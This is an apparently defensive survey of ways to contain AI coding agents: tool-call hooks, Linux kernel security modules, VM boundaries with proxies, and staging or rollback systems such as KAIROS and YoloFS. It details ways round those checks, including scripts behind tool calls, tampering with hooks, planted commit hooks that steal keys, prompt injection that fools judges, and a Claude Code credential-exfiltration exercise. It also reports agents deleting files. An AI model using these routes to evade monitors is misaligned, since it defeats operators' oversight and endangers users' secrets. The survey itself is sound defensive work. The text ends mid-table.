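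*Agenra* shows how specific these conditions can be. Its core, a compiled Lean program with proofs, checks each tool call. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues assume that every relevant write and message passes through a point the monitor covers, and that calls happen one at a time, although many agent frameworks run them in parallel. They also trust the Python code that translates each call for the core. The barrier between the agent and that code doesn't isolate arbitrary Python programs, so the guarantee wouldn't cover a coding agent that could run its own code in the same process. The operator would first have to put the agent's code in a separate sandbox.

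The assumption can fail at well-resourced companies too, as OpenAI found when its agents reached the internet. A proof about the rules for approved connections would not have applied to a connection that never reached the check.

The guarantees also cover only what an event describes. In David and colleagues' web example, an event contains a request's destination, method and size, but not its content. A secret hidden in a request to an approved host would pass, as would any other harmful action within the agent's permissions.

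### Whether anyone can verify the trusted part

The most serious objection is that almost nobody runs agents on a system that meets Anderson's third requirement. A blocking check inside the Linux kernel is only as reliable as the kernel, which is far larger than the GCOS III that Anderson considered too big to analyse. Hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines, are usually smaller but still large. On this view, calling such software a "reference monitor" for coding agents is optimistic, because nobody has fully checked it.

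The 1972 panel faced the same problem with far weaker tools. According to the second volume of the study, nobody had yet proved the correctness of a program longer than a few hundred lines, and even a minimal security system would be at least 10 to 100 times as long. The panel proposed gathering everything that decides on access into a *security kernel*, outside the rest of the operating system, so that designers would have to verify only the kernel. It also suggested giving each user a separate virtual machine and putting file control on its own small computer.

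The 2026 papers follow the same approach. The model and the agent program, the largest and least predictable parts, need no verification. In the design of Ciliberto and colleagues, the parties trust a small proof checker, the rest of the Airlock's software (which is open to inspection), and the tool descriptions.

A small checker isn't enough by itself, because under Anderson's rule about exceptions, any program that could let an action bypass the checker belongs to the trusted part. If the checker and the agent share a Linux kernel, the trusted part includes that kernel. The operator can shrink the trusted part by giving the agent a virtual machine with its own kernel. A flaw in that kernel then lets the agent take over its own virtual machine but not the machine outside it. The operator must still trust the hypervisor and whatever passes files and messages across the boundary, and a narrower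 boundary leaves less to analyse.

Verification is also starting to take less work. Ciliberto and colleagues expect AI to remove much of the work that writing specifications and proofs has historically taken, and the formalized proof of Fermat's Last Theorem supports this. Software is harder to verify than a theorem in one respect, because somebody first has to write down what the hypervisor should do and how the hardware behaves. If that specification is wrong, a proof based on it offers no protection.

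The objection is right that most operators can't claim Anderson's full guarantee today, but this doesn't favour watching instead, because a watcher on the same machine gets its reports from the same unverified kernel. Saltzer and Schroeder described their own principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and it is reasonable to treat the third requirement the same way. A monitor that hasn't been completely verified may contain a flaw, but the agent has to find it, whereas a reactive watcher lets a fast, irreversible action through even when it works perfectly.

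Any verification also goes out of date when the code changes. Anderson required a new certification after each update, and Linux developers repaired two faults in fanotify alone between April and August 2026. Operators should install such repairs promptly, but they are then running a kernel version that nobody has analysed. Repeating the analysis after every update is realistic only if the trusted part is small and rarely changes.

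## Where to place a check that every action must pass

An operator can place a blocking check at the tool call, in the operating system's kernel, or at the edge of the container or virtual machine where the agent works. A check at the tool call has the most information about what the agent is trying to do, but it is the easiest to bypass. There are few ways to bypass a check at the edge of a virtual machine, but it can inspect only files and network traffic.

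### Hooks on tool calls

A tool-call hook is a program that the agent software runs automatically at a fixed point in its loop. Claude Code offers one hook before each tool call and another after it. TrueFoundry, a software vendor, warns in its documentation that the later hook can't prevent or undo anything, because by then the tool has written the file or called the service. If that hook "blocks" a call, it only replaces the result that the model reads.

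Prempti uses the earlier hook. It is an experimental tool from the team behind Falco, an open-source security monitor for servers and containers, and it came out in May 2026. Grasso, in *Introducing Prempti*, describes how it handles a tool call:

1. The model writes a tool call, and the hook runs before the agent program carries it out.
2. The hook passes the call to Falco, which runs as an ordinary program on the same machine.
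3. Falco compares the tool's name, the text of the command, the file path and the working directory with its rules.
4. The rules produce one of three verdicts: allow the call, deny it, or ask the user.
5. The agent program acts on the verdict. If Falco denied the call, the agent also receives the reason.

Prempti has two modes. In guardrails mode, the default, the verdicts take effect. In monitor mode, Falco evaluates the same rules and writes the same log, but every call goes ahead. Grasso recommends running monitor mode for a few sessions first, to find out what the agent normally touches and adjust the rules. This is sensible, but an operator who never switches to guardrails mode has only after-the-fact monitoring, even though the rules run before each action.

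The default rules deny access to SSH keys, cloud credentials and `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords. They prompt the user when the agent accesses files outside the project. They also cover common ways of planting code that runs later, including commit hooks like the one in Hempel and colleagues' example.

This placement takes little setup. Prempti needs no administrator rights or kernel changes, and it works with Claude Code on Linux, macOS and Windows. The hook receives the tool's name and arguments, so it can also evaluate some actions that a check in the developer's own kernel can't. Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents* includes web fetches and calls to MCP servers among the calls that Prempti checks and records.

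Rules about shell commands are harder to write because they match text, and the same command can be written in several ways. Grasso's example rule, which stops the agent from feeding text straight into a shell, matches three patterns. A later version from CNCF, the foundation that hosts the Falco project, matches seven, adding spellings without a space and a different notation for the same operation.

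### What a script can do behind a tool call

Suppose the agent writes `report.py` and then runs it. The hook evaluates two tool calls, one that saves a file in the project and one that starts Python. The running script may then read a credentials file, delete a folder and connect to an outside host. The hook doesn't evaluate these operations, because the script makes system calls directly to the kernel without any further tool calls from the model.

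The hook could examine the script's text when the agent saves it, but it would have to predict what the program will do. The script may call an installed package with thousands of lines of code, or act on data it downloads while running. In Grasso's example of a compiled program, Falco receives the commands that compile and start the program, but nothing about what it does afterwards.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the placement of a check matters. The test used 38 rules from the instruction files that developers write for their agents, such as "run the full test suite before committing". For each rule, a coding agent produced two records of work that followed it and three that broke it: one directly through a tool call, one through a script, and one through a file that looked harmless. Three checks at the tool-call level, one of them a language model, detected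 between 34% and 40% of the 114 violations, and almost none of those in harmless-looking files. The ActPlane system, which checks in the kernel, detected 77% of all violations. All four systems performed about equally well on direct violations.

These percentages show that a hook's results on direct tool calls are a poor guide to its results on scripts. They don't measure how often agents break rules indirectly in ordinary work, because the researchers chose the mix of violations.

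Prempti is also exposed to tampering. It runs under the user's account and keeps custom rules in the user's home folder. A coding agent usually runs under the same account, so ordinary file permissions don't protect Prempti from a script that the agent runs. Grasso acknowledges these limits, writing that Prempti is "not a sandbox". Prempti doesn't meet Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, but it can stop plain mistakes and report to the agent which rule the action would have broken.

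### Security hooks in the Linux kernel

Every script and compiled program has to use system calls to reach files and the network, so a check inside the kernel covers those programs as well as the agent's own tools. Linux has had a general framework for such checks since December 2003. *Linux Security Modules*, by Smalley, Fraser and Vance, traces it to a 2001 presentation by the US National Security Agency, to which Linus Torvalds responded by asking for a framework that could support many different security systems. The framework adds calls to hook functions at critical points in the kernel's code, but it provides no extra security until a security module uses those hooks.

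When a script asks to open a file, the kernel calls the security hook after it has found the file but before it opens it. If an active security module refuses, the script gets an error. Checking at this point avoids the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw, in which the path is changed to point to a different file after the check.

Landlock is a security module that programs can use without administrator rights. A program lists the actions to restrict and the folders where they are still allowed, then applies these rules to itself (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). Any process it starts afterwards inherits the rules, and a process can add more rules to itself but cannot remove any.

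An operator can therefore use a small launcher that restricts itself and then starts the agent. The rules might let the agent read and run the programs in `/usr`, read and write the project folder, and access no other files. The agent then can't open the user's cloud credentials, whether it tries through the file tool, the shell or a program it compiled. Landlock can also stop the agent and any processes it starts from sending signals to processes outside the restricted group, so the agent can't kill a watcher that way.

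The operator has to list the folders the agent needs rather than the ones it must not touch. Within one set of rules, access to a folder includes everything below it, so a rule that allows access to the home folder also allows access to the credentials inside it. Listing the needed folders takes more work at the start, but it fits Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse access unless a rule permits it.

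Landlock has several gaps that matter for a coding agent:

- Its network rules name port numbers, not hosts. Nearly all secure websites use the same port, so a rule that lets the agent download packages also lets it connect to any other secure site.
- The rules don't cover files that the launcher opened before it applied them.
- Landlock can't yet restrict some operations, such as changing a file's permissions or looking up its size. An agent shut out of a folder might still change the permissions of the user's files in it.
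- The kernel doesn't log refusals for newly started programs unless the launcher asks for it, so an operator may have no record of what the agent's commands attempted.

Older kernels support fewer restrictions. Salaün advises developers to check what the running kernel offers and apply as much of it as possible. For a program that protects itself on many machines, partial protection is better than none. An operator who relies on a particular limit to contain an agent should instead have the launcher refuse to start the agent if the kernel doesn't support that limit.

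### eBPF that observes and eBPF that denies

eBPF lets a privileged user load small programs into a running kernel, which checks them before they run. Many security products use it, but the name doesn't indicate whether a product can stop anything. That depends on where the program is attached and what it returns.

An eBPF program can be attached to a *tracepoint*, a place in the kernel's code that reports an event. There it can record the event or kill the process, but it can't refuse the operation. A program attached to a security hook can refuse it. In the example in eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM*, a process requests a network socket, and the kernel creates it if the eBPF program returns 0 and refuses if the program returns an error.

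A program attached to a security hook may observe actions without blocking them. The Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* includes an example that checks for a suspicious change to a program's memory, and the same code can either refuse the change or write an audit record. An operator should therefore test whether a forbidden action fails, since a log entry shows only that the action was detected. The test is also worth repeating after any change to how the program is attached, because an eBPF program's return values are reversed when it covers only a chosen group of processes, so 0 refuses and 1 allows.

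ActPlane uses both kinds of eBPF. Each of its rules has one of three results. *Block* uses a security hook to stop an operation before it happens. *Kill* uses a tracepoint to end the process after the operation has happened. *Notify* lets the operation through and sends the agent a message.

One of ActPlane's rules kills `git` when the agent tries to commit code, unless the tests have passed since the agent last edited the source files. The operation that triggers the kill is the start of `git`, so the commit has probably not been made yet. If the operation were sending a secret to an outside host, killing the process afterwards would be too late, and only *block* would help.

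ActPlane enforces rules that depend on earlier events by attaching labels to processes and files. For example, when a process reads a file of passwords, ActPlane labels the process, the files it writes and the processes it starts. A rule can then block labelled processes from connecting to outside hosts. This is Schneider's rule against sending after reading, with the state following the data from one process to the next.

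The part of ActPlane that runs in the kernel has about 1,800 lines of code, few enough for a careful person to review, although it still depends on the rest of the Linux kernel. The agent can't change rules that the operator loads before it starts. It can add its own rules while working, but only ones that tighten the limits.

### What ActPlane stopped and what it missed

Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 361 office and personal-assistant tasks that each required an unsafe act, such as sending out credentials or changing financial records. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped the unsafe act in 78 of those 106 tasks (74%). It also fired on 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it, because a harmless operation resembled a forbidden one.

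In the other 28 unsafe tasks, the agent finished the harmful act without triggering a rule. In some, the harm was in a chat message or the text of a file, which ActPlane doesn't judge. In others, the agent uploaded a file or changed a database inside a separate service. The rules for these cases were correct, but the agent acted through a path that ActPlane's hooks didn't cover. Better rules would not have fixed this failure of complete mediation.

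The 74% figure may be too high for an agent that is attacked while it works. A language model wrote the rules from each task's description, which often named the unsafe act. An attacker's instruction in a web page would not appear in the description. None of the tasks involved programming, so the figure is only a rough guide for coding agents.

Many of the instructions that developers give coding agents can't become kernel rules. Zheng and colleagues found 1,361 rules for agents in the instruction files of 64 software projects. The kernel could enforce 45% of them, because they concern particular programs, files, connections or the order of events. Checking another 38% would require reading a file's contents, and the remaining 17% concern only the agent's reasoning or style.

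Rules about program names are also weaker than rules about effects. An agent can avoid a rule that names `git` by using a different program for the same job. That program still has to write files and open connections, so a rule that restricts writes to a protected folder or connections to an outside host would still apply.

Telling the agent why the kernel refused an action helps it comply. In the experiment with 38 rules, an agent that received only a general error complied after 31% of the violations that ActPlane detected. With an explanation, it complied after 98%. The version with explanations also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 records of harmless work, nearly always because a rule was too broad, while the version without them interfered with one. A refusal contains the agent with or without an explanation, but without one the agent may keep trying or give up on a legitimate task.

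ActPlane slows the machine down only slightly. With 32 rules, it added 1.9% to the time needed to replay an agent's work and 6.5% to the time needed to build the Linux kernel, which opens files and starts programs constantly. With 100 rules, the added time stayed below 8.4%. These runs didn't trigger any rules, so they measure only the time spent checking. On 21 real coding tasks, agents under ActPlane scored about 10 points higher for implementation and testing than agents without it. The sample is small, but the limits did not appear to hinder the agents.

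### The edge of a container or virtual machine

An operator can give the agent an environment that contains only what the task needs, instead of judging each operation. The operator chooses which folders to share with the environment and sends the agent's network traffic through a *proxy*, a program that passes on requests to approved hosts and refuses the rest. The agent can do almost anything inside the environment, because the effects that matter have to go through the shared folders or the proxy.

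The strength of this boundary depends partly on the kernel behind it. Programs in an ordinary container make system calls directly to the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let them escape. gVisor adds a layer between the programs and the host's kernel. According to Docker, a component called the Sentry intercepts every system call and handles it with its own versions of the file system, network and memory management. The Sentry calls the host's kernel only when necessary, through a small set of filtered calls. A virtual machine goes further by giving the agent a separate kernel.

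Anthropic uses a different arrangement for each of three products.

In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container's files last for one session, and the code has no access to the user's own machine. The code can do little harm to the user, but Claude also can't work on a project on the user's disk.

Claude Code needs that access, so it uses a sandbox built from the operating system's own features, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, which is closer to a kernel check than to a separate machine. Commands can read files and can write inside the project folder, but by default they can't use the network. The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Users approved nearly all prompts, so they would probably have approved most of the ones it removed. The figure measures the drop in interruptions rather than the harm prevented,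 but the sandbox keeps working when the user has stopped paying attention.

The sandbox has a built-in exception, because a process outside it decides whether to apply it to each command. According to Anthropic, a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's click can get that process to run a command without the sandbox, so some actions can bypass the check.

Claude Cowork, the agent for office work, runs code in a full virtual machine. Most of its users can't judge shell commands, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that doesn't depend on their decisions. Only the folder the user chose and Claude's settings folder are available inside the virtual machine. The user's credentials stay on the host, and the virtual machine receives a limited session token that Anthropic can cancel separately. Folders can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. Two of the six isolation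 mechanisms work from outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would hold even if the agent gained full control of it.

Anthropic first ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent program out, leaving inside only the code that Claude runs. It considers the security impact minimal because that code still faces the same limits. It also moved the local MCP servers out, partly because some need to work with other programs on the host. The servers' effects no longer pass through the boundary, so an administrator has to decide which servers to trust.

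The virtual machine's boundary also limits monitoring from outside. Companies often run security software that monitors every process on an employee's computer, but the whole virtual machine appears to that software as a single process. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs from inside the machine afterwards, but says this "is not the same as live monitoring". A company that wants both containment and a detailed record therefore needs a way to get reports out of the virtual machine, and should plan for it before deployment.

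Anthropic found the components it wrote itself less reliable than the standard ones. The hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp held up, but a proxy Anthropic had written let data out through an approved address. An operator should be suspicious of any proxy or translation layer written for one deployment, since few people have tried to break it.

### Why files and network both need limits

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox has to isolate both the file system and the network. If the network is open, an agent under an attacker's control can send out any secret it can read. If the file system is open, the agent can change files that let it escape the sandbox and gain network access.

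Anthropic drew the same lesson from its February 2026 exercise, in which Claude Code sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that judge intent had little evidence to use because the instruction came from the user. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result is not a general success rate for such attacks.

A fixed rule at any of the three placements could have blocked part of this, because it doesn't depend on what the user wants. Prempti's default rules deny a tool call that reads the credentials file, but a script might read the file even if its path doesn't appear in the tool call. With Landlock, an operator can leave the credentials folder off the list of allowed folders, so that no script can open the file. A virtual machine that shares only the project folder doesn't contain the file, and its proxy can refuse the outside address. Claude Code's sandbox, with the defaults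 Anthropic describes, would let the agent read the file but not send it. The exercise is therefore a reason not to rely on judgements about intent. Tool-call hooks may still be useful, though they leave more routes open than the other two placements.

Staff later shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack, and someone pointed out that other agents read Slack too. The staff added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked the prompt up. None of the checks above would have covered this exposure to other agents, because limits on one agent don't restrict another agent that reads the same text and has wider access.

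The most reliable way to protect a credential is to keep it out of the agent's environment. *Docker Sandboxes Kits* (Bisi, 2026) describes a product that does this. The agent runs in a *microVM*, a small virtual machine, and a proxy on the host adds the credential to the agent's outgoing requests. The agent never holds the credential, but it can still misuse the service through the proxy, so the operator also has to limit what the credential permits.

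### Products available in late 2026

Most of the recent products put the check at the edge of an isolated environment. Docker's microVMs run on a developer's laptop, and according to InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026), Docker now also hosts them on its own servers, where the same commands work. Willison's *External sandboxes for coding agents* (2026) presents three prototypes for the agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi. These send every command the agent runs to a separate Linux sandbox that can reach only the folders and hosts the user allows.

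Some products combine placements. According to NVIDIA, the open-source sandbox OpenShell uses Landlock for files, seccomp for system calls, and network rules that block every outgoing connection unless a rule allows it. The network rules can tell one host from another, which Landlock cannot do. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026) compares OpenShell, Docker Sandboxes, nono and Microsandbox.

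A sandbox from this list may still let some attacks through. TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reports a test from September 2026 of four sandboxes against six kinds of attack, using a made-up application with a file full of keys. The four were Claude Code's own sandbox, nono, and two that TNG had built. None of them blocked every attack, though each did better than no sandbox. TNG had an interest in the outcome, so its admission that its own two sandboxes let attacks through is more believable.

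An operator who can set up only one of the three placements should usually choose the boundary with a proxy, because it doesn't depend on recognising a bad command or predicting what a script will do. An operator who can add the others can use kernel rules to set finer limits inside the boundary, and a tool-call hook to send the agent an explanation of those limits or refer an unusual request to a person.

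| Placement | What the check can judge | What it doesn't cover | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook on tool calls | The tool, the command text and the arguments, including calls to remote tools | What a script or program does once it is running | Easy to install, but text rules need regular additions |
| Linux kernel | File access, program starts and connections by any process, where a hook exists | The purpose of an action, most content, and work done on other machines | Up to 8.4% more running time in ActPlane's tests, and administrator rights for eBPF |
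| Edge of a container or virtual machine | Access to shared folders, and network traffic through the proxy | Events inside, harm through permitted folders and hosts, and tools that run outside | Start-up time, and less visibility for security software |

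## Holding an action back until it has been judged

A blocking check usually has to allow or refuse an action at once, even when the evidence it needs doesn't exist yet. For example, when an agent writes a commit hook, the write looks much the same whether the hook will tidy the code or steal a key. Refusing all such writes would stop ordinary setup work, and allowing them may let an attack through. A monitor that stages file changes and holds outgoing requests can decide later, when it has more evidence.

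### Two older forms of the idea

Fault-tolerant systems save their state from time to time so that they can return to it after a crash, but doing so doesn't undo output they have already sent to the outside world. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues) gives the examples of a printer, which can't unprint a character, and a cash machine, which can't recover the money it has paid out. Before a fault-tolerant system sends any output, it must therefore make sure that it could recover the state that produced the output. Engineers call this the *output commit problem*. Solving it delays output, which has to wait until the system has saved enough to recover that state.

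Crash recovery requires only that an output match a state the system can recover, even if the output is a mistake. A monitor for an agent must also judge whether to release the output.

The other half of the idea came from databases. Many databases use locks, which keep other programs away from data while one program works on it. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, proposed doing without locks. In their method, a transaction (a group of reads and writes that belong together) first reads data without restriction and makes all its changes on private copies. The database then validates the transaction. If it passes, the copies become the real data; otherwise, the database discards them and the transaction starts again.

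In the simplest version, transaction T passes if

W(U) ∩ R(T) = ∅

for every transaction U that finished writing while T was running, where W(U) is the set of items U wrote and R(T) is the set T read. In other words, nobody has changed anything that T relied on.

This "optimistic" method is worthwhile when conflicts are rare. If two programs each pick one of n items at random, they need a lock only about once in n transactions. By the same reasoning, it makes sense to hold back an agent's effects if most of what the agent does is acceptable.

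The analogy has limits. Kung and Robinson leave reads unrestricted because reading can't damage a database, but an agent that has read a private key can leak it. A database can also restart a failed transaction from a clean state, whereas an agent may remember work the monitor discarded.

### How KAIROS holds an effect

KAIROS, which Hempel and colleagues published in October 2026, applies this approach to an unmodified coding agent. The agent runs in a small virtual machine and can affect things outside it only through a file channel and a network channel.

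The file channel is *copy-on-write*. The user's project folder is a read-only lower layer, and every change the agent makes goes into a separate upper layer. The agent works with a merged view of the two, so it can edit a file and run the edited version without changing the real folder.

A firewall sends all of the virtual machine's outgoing traffic to a proxy on the host. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the virtual machine trusts a certificate that lets the proxy decrypt and inspect each request. Traffic to the company that runs the agent's model is an exception. The proxy logs it but always lets it through.

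For each effect, KAIROS reaches one of three verdicts:

- **Refuse**, if one of the operator's rules forbids the effect.
- **Release**, if the values that steer the effect come from a trusted source and its destination may receive the data it carries.
- **Defer**, in every other case.

The values that steer an effect include its destination, its recipient and the command it runs. If the user's task names a web address, KAIROS releases a request to that address as long as the request carries only public data. KAIROS defers the same request if the agent found the address in an email.

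KAIROS can't follow a value through the model, so it compares text at the boundary. It records the values the agent has received from trusted sources and trusts a steering value only if it matches one of them, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. To detect sensitive data, it searches the whole effect for any text that came from a sensitive source. An agent that deliberately encodes a secret would defeat this search, and Hempel and colleagues exclude that case from their claims about authorization. The encoded secret still has to go through the monitor before it can leave, but the monitor may release it.

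What happens to a deferred effect depends on whether the agent can go on without it:

| Class of effect | Example in KAIROS | While the decision is open |
|---|---|---|
| Stageable | Writing or deleting a project file | The change stays in the upper layer, where the agent can use it |
| Stallable | A web request that changes something, such as submitting a form | The proxy keeps the request, and the agent gets a stand-in reply |
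| Blocking | A web request that fetches a page | The agent waits for a decision |

KAIROS sorts web requests by their declared method, which is a rough guide to whether they can be held back. For example, an agent that asks a cloud service for a new server needs the server's address from the reply, and a stand-in reply can't supply it.

After KAIROS defers a first effect, it also holds the effects that follow, because they may depend on a change that is never applied. A separate judge then decides whether to approve the deferred effects. In the tests the judge was a language model with no tools, but it could be a person. The judge receives the user's task, the operator's policy, the sequence of events and the origin of each value. If it approves, KAIROS applies the staged changes and sends the stalled request. If it refuses, KAIROS discards them and tells the agent, which might otherwise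 continue as if the request had been sent.

The judge can release only actions the policy deferred, so it can't overturn the policy's refusals. If the judge crashes or gives an unreadable answer, KAIROS refuses the action. These limits matter because the judge reads text that an attacker may have written to persuade it.

### A commit hook that reveals its purpose late

The planted commit hook shows what the delay is for:

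1. The agent writes the hook that the attacker's web guide calls for. No rule forbids this, but the content comes from an untrusted page, so KAIROS defers the write and keeps the hook in the upper layer.
2. The agent commits some code, which runs the hook inside the virtual machine.
3. The hook tries to send the user's private key to the attacker, and the policy refuses the request.
4. The judge now has the attempted theft as evidence and discards the hook. The real project folder never contained it.

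A monitor that could only allow or refuse would have had to decide at step 1. If it had allowed the write, the refusal at step 3 would have protected the key that time, but the hook would have stayed in the project. The user's next commit might have run it outside the virtual machine, where no proxy could have blocked it.

The delay helps only if the hook misbehaves before the judge has to decide, and KAIROS decides on everything it holds by the end of the task. A hook written to wait a week would do nothing suspicious in that time, so the judge would have little more than the hook's text to go on. The prototype may also have to decide sooner. Its file system has only one writable layer, so it can hold only one group of effects at a time, and a second effect that needs holding forces a decision on the first group.

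### What the tests of KAIROS measured

The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and messaging applications. In 629 attack cases, the content the agent reads contains an instruction from an attacker. Hempel and colleagues ran the agent and the judge on GPT-4.1 and compared KAIROS with several other defences:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
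|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Repeating the user's task after untrusted text | 44.6% | 87.6% | 63.7% |
| Progent, which limits tool calls to a policy derived from the task | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL, which turns the task into a fixed program | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| Strict KAIROS, which refuses instead of deferring | About the same as KAIROS | 42.7% | 34.7% |

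The most informative comparison is with the strict version, which stopped attacks about as well as full KAIROS. On this benchmark, then, the policy provided the security, and deferring effects to a judge restored the work that the strict version lost. When there was no attack, the policy released 83% of effects by itself, and the judge wrongly refused one of the rest.

KAIROS's small lead over the undefended agent on ordinary tasks is probably noise, since each configuration ran only once. Its larger lead under attack probably arises because an undefended agent that follows an attacker's instruction often abandons the user's task, whereas KAIROS blocks the action and tells the agent to continue with the rest of the task.

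Longer, less predictable work was harder for KAIROS. AgentDyn has 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent must plan as it discovers information. On these, KAIROS cut attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 55.5% to 37.1%. Tasks that continued past one held effect succeeded 90% as often as usual, and those that continued past two or more succeeded 62% as often. Releasing an effect doesn't mark its values as trusted, so KAIROS may defer the same web address repeatedly. This is worrying for coding agents, whose sessions can run to hundreds of steps.

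In a third benchmark, AutoDojo, an attacker rewrites each instruction over six rounds to get past the defence. These attacks succeeded in 8.8% of cases against KAIROS, 7.7% against Progent and 52.4% against an undefended agent. The attacks that beat KAIROS targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the judge treated the attacker's text in that document as the user's wishes. The attacker could learn only whether each attempt had worked, so an attacker that also knew the judge's instructions would probably do better.

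None of these benchmarks exercised the virtual machine. Their tools are simulated objects in memory, so Hempel and colleagues used an adapter to turn each tool call into an event for KAIROS. The policy also had information about which tools were reversible and which argument named the destination, while the real boundary provides only paths, addresses and bytes. The benchmarks also lack attacks like the commit hook, which is built from steps that each look legitimate. The figures are good evidence for the policy and the judge on named actions, but they provide little evidence about the case that motivated the design.

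Most of the agent models were also old by late 2026. AgentDyn ran on GPT-4o and AutoDojo on GPT-4o-mini. The newest agent in the main comparison, Qwen3.6-35B, gave a similar result on AgentDojo, with attack success falling from 28.3% to 1.3%.

The researchers did measure the speed of the real file and network channels, where KAIROS added about 1.9 ms to each file operation and 1.2 ms to each web request. These delays are negligible next to the seconds a model takes to write its next step, but a large build that performed 100,000 file operations in the project folder one after another would take more than three minutes longer. Calls to the judge also raised the number of tokens, the units of text a model processes, by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack.

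### Snapshots, version control and disposable copies

Many operators already have a simpler way to undo an agent's changes, such as a snapshot of the disk or the project's history in Git, the usual version-control program. The agent changes the real files, and the operator can restore them afterwards.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the reports of actual or demonstrated harm that showed whether recovery was possible, the damage was unrecoverable in 40%, took substantial work to repair in 29%, and was easy to fix in 31%, for example with Git. People are less likely to report a mistake they fixed in a minute, so the share of unrecoverable mistakes in everyday use is probably lower.

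Git tracks only chosen files inside the project, but 42% of the harm that Zhong and colleagues classified reached beyond the project. Git also skips files the user has set to be ignored, which often include passwords and large data files. The agent can delete Git's history, which is stored in an ordinary folder, `.git`. A snapshot of the whole disk covers more, but restoring it can erase work the user has done since it was taken.

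In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested Git on five scripted failures over 15 trials. Git's ordinary restore and reset commands left a median of 73 differences from the original files, mostly because Git doesn't track new files until someone adds them, and the follow-up task failed in every trial. Deleting untracked files as well brought the median to zero, but three trials still failed because Git had not restored the files' permissions. The Cordon system, which staged the changes instead of applying them, passed all 15 trials and discarded the changes in about 4 ms.

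Restoring files also leaves running programs untouched. A server that the agent started may still hold the discarded settings in memory, which no longer match the restored files. *DeltaBox* (2026) addresses this by saving and restoring files and running programs together, within milliseconds.

An operator can also give the agent a disposable copy of the project in a container or virtual machine and, if the task goes badly, delete the files and running programs together. A risk remains when the task goes well, because somebody who copies the results out may also copy a planted hook.

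### Staging systems built for agents

YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built, holds every file change until the user accepts it. The agent can't accept its own changes. YoloFS covers all the files the agent can reach, including those outside the project. After each command, it takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can restore the files to an earlier state.

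The YoloFS evaluation included 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the changes as normal in the other three, including one where a deployment script deleted the original source code after copying it, but YoloFS was still holding those changes for the user's decision.

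The test ended before any human review, so it is unknown whether a user would have caught those three. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a real session can change thousands of files. Users who approve nearly every permission prompt may well approve a long list of changes too. One review at the end should still be easier than hundreds of interruptions, and it shows actual changes instead of commands. Holding changes back also adds little delay. In a test that repeatedly edited and built the Linux kernel, YoloFS ran as fast as an ordinary file system, apart from 3.5 seconds at the end to apply more than 100,000 files.

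YoloFS leaves network requests to other tools. Cordon stages file changes and holds outgoing messages in an *outbox* until it has checked the task as a whole. Checking the whole task can reveal harm that isn't visible in any single command. In one test, a clean-up command stays inside an allowed folder but deletes far more files than the policy permits. Cordon counts the staged deletions and discards them.

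Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows with risks of this sort. Cordon stopped all 45 harmful effects in time, while stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14. Because the team designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, the perfect score shows that the system works as intended, but not how many unfamiliar attacks it would stop. To save time, Cordon's snapshots skip some busy folders, including `.git`, where a planted commit hook would normally go.

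Staged work can go out of date while it waits. Suppose one agent plans to cancel a customer's order while another is changing its delivery address. The system in *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) handles this much as Kung and Robinson did. It waits until earlier work on the same order has finished, and restarts the task if something the agent read has changed. In simulated runs with four agents, locking the order only during each tool call allowed about five conflicts per run, while Atomix allowed none in 100 runs.

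Some systems use staging only for speed. *TomasuLLM* (2026) runs tool calls before the agent requests them and hides the results until it has confirmed that the agent has requested the action, that the data the call read is still current, and that the output and effects match those of a normal run. A harmful action that the agent requested would pass these checks. *AOSpec* (2026) also runs actions early, but never those whose effects it can't isolate. Both systems would need a separate judge to contain an agent.

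### What no rollback restores

Rollback works on state that the operator controls, and a sent email is in somebody else's mailbox. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a sandbox that restores files from snapshots, and acknowledges that an HTTP request "cannot be 'un-sent'" that way. If an agent has started a rented cloud server, restoring the local files leaves the server running, and the operator has to send the provider a second request to shut it down.

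Such a repair is called *compensation*. It suits a refundable hotel booking, though the hotel may charge a fee and other guests may have found it full in the meantime. For messages it is nearly useless, as Mohammadi and colleagues showed with 500 simulated workflows that failed or were cancelled, so that their final email should never have gone out:

| Method | Emails that went out anyway |
|---|---|
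| Hold the email until the whole task succeeds | 0 of 500 |
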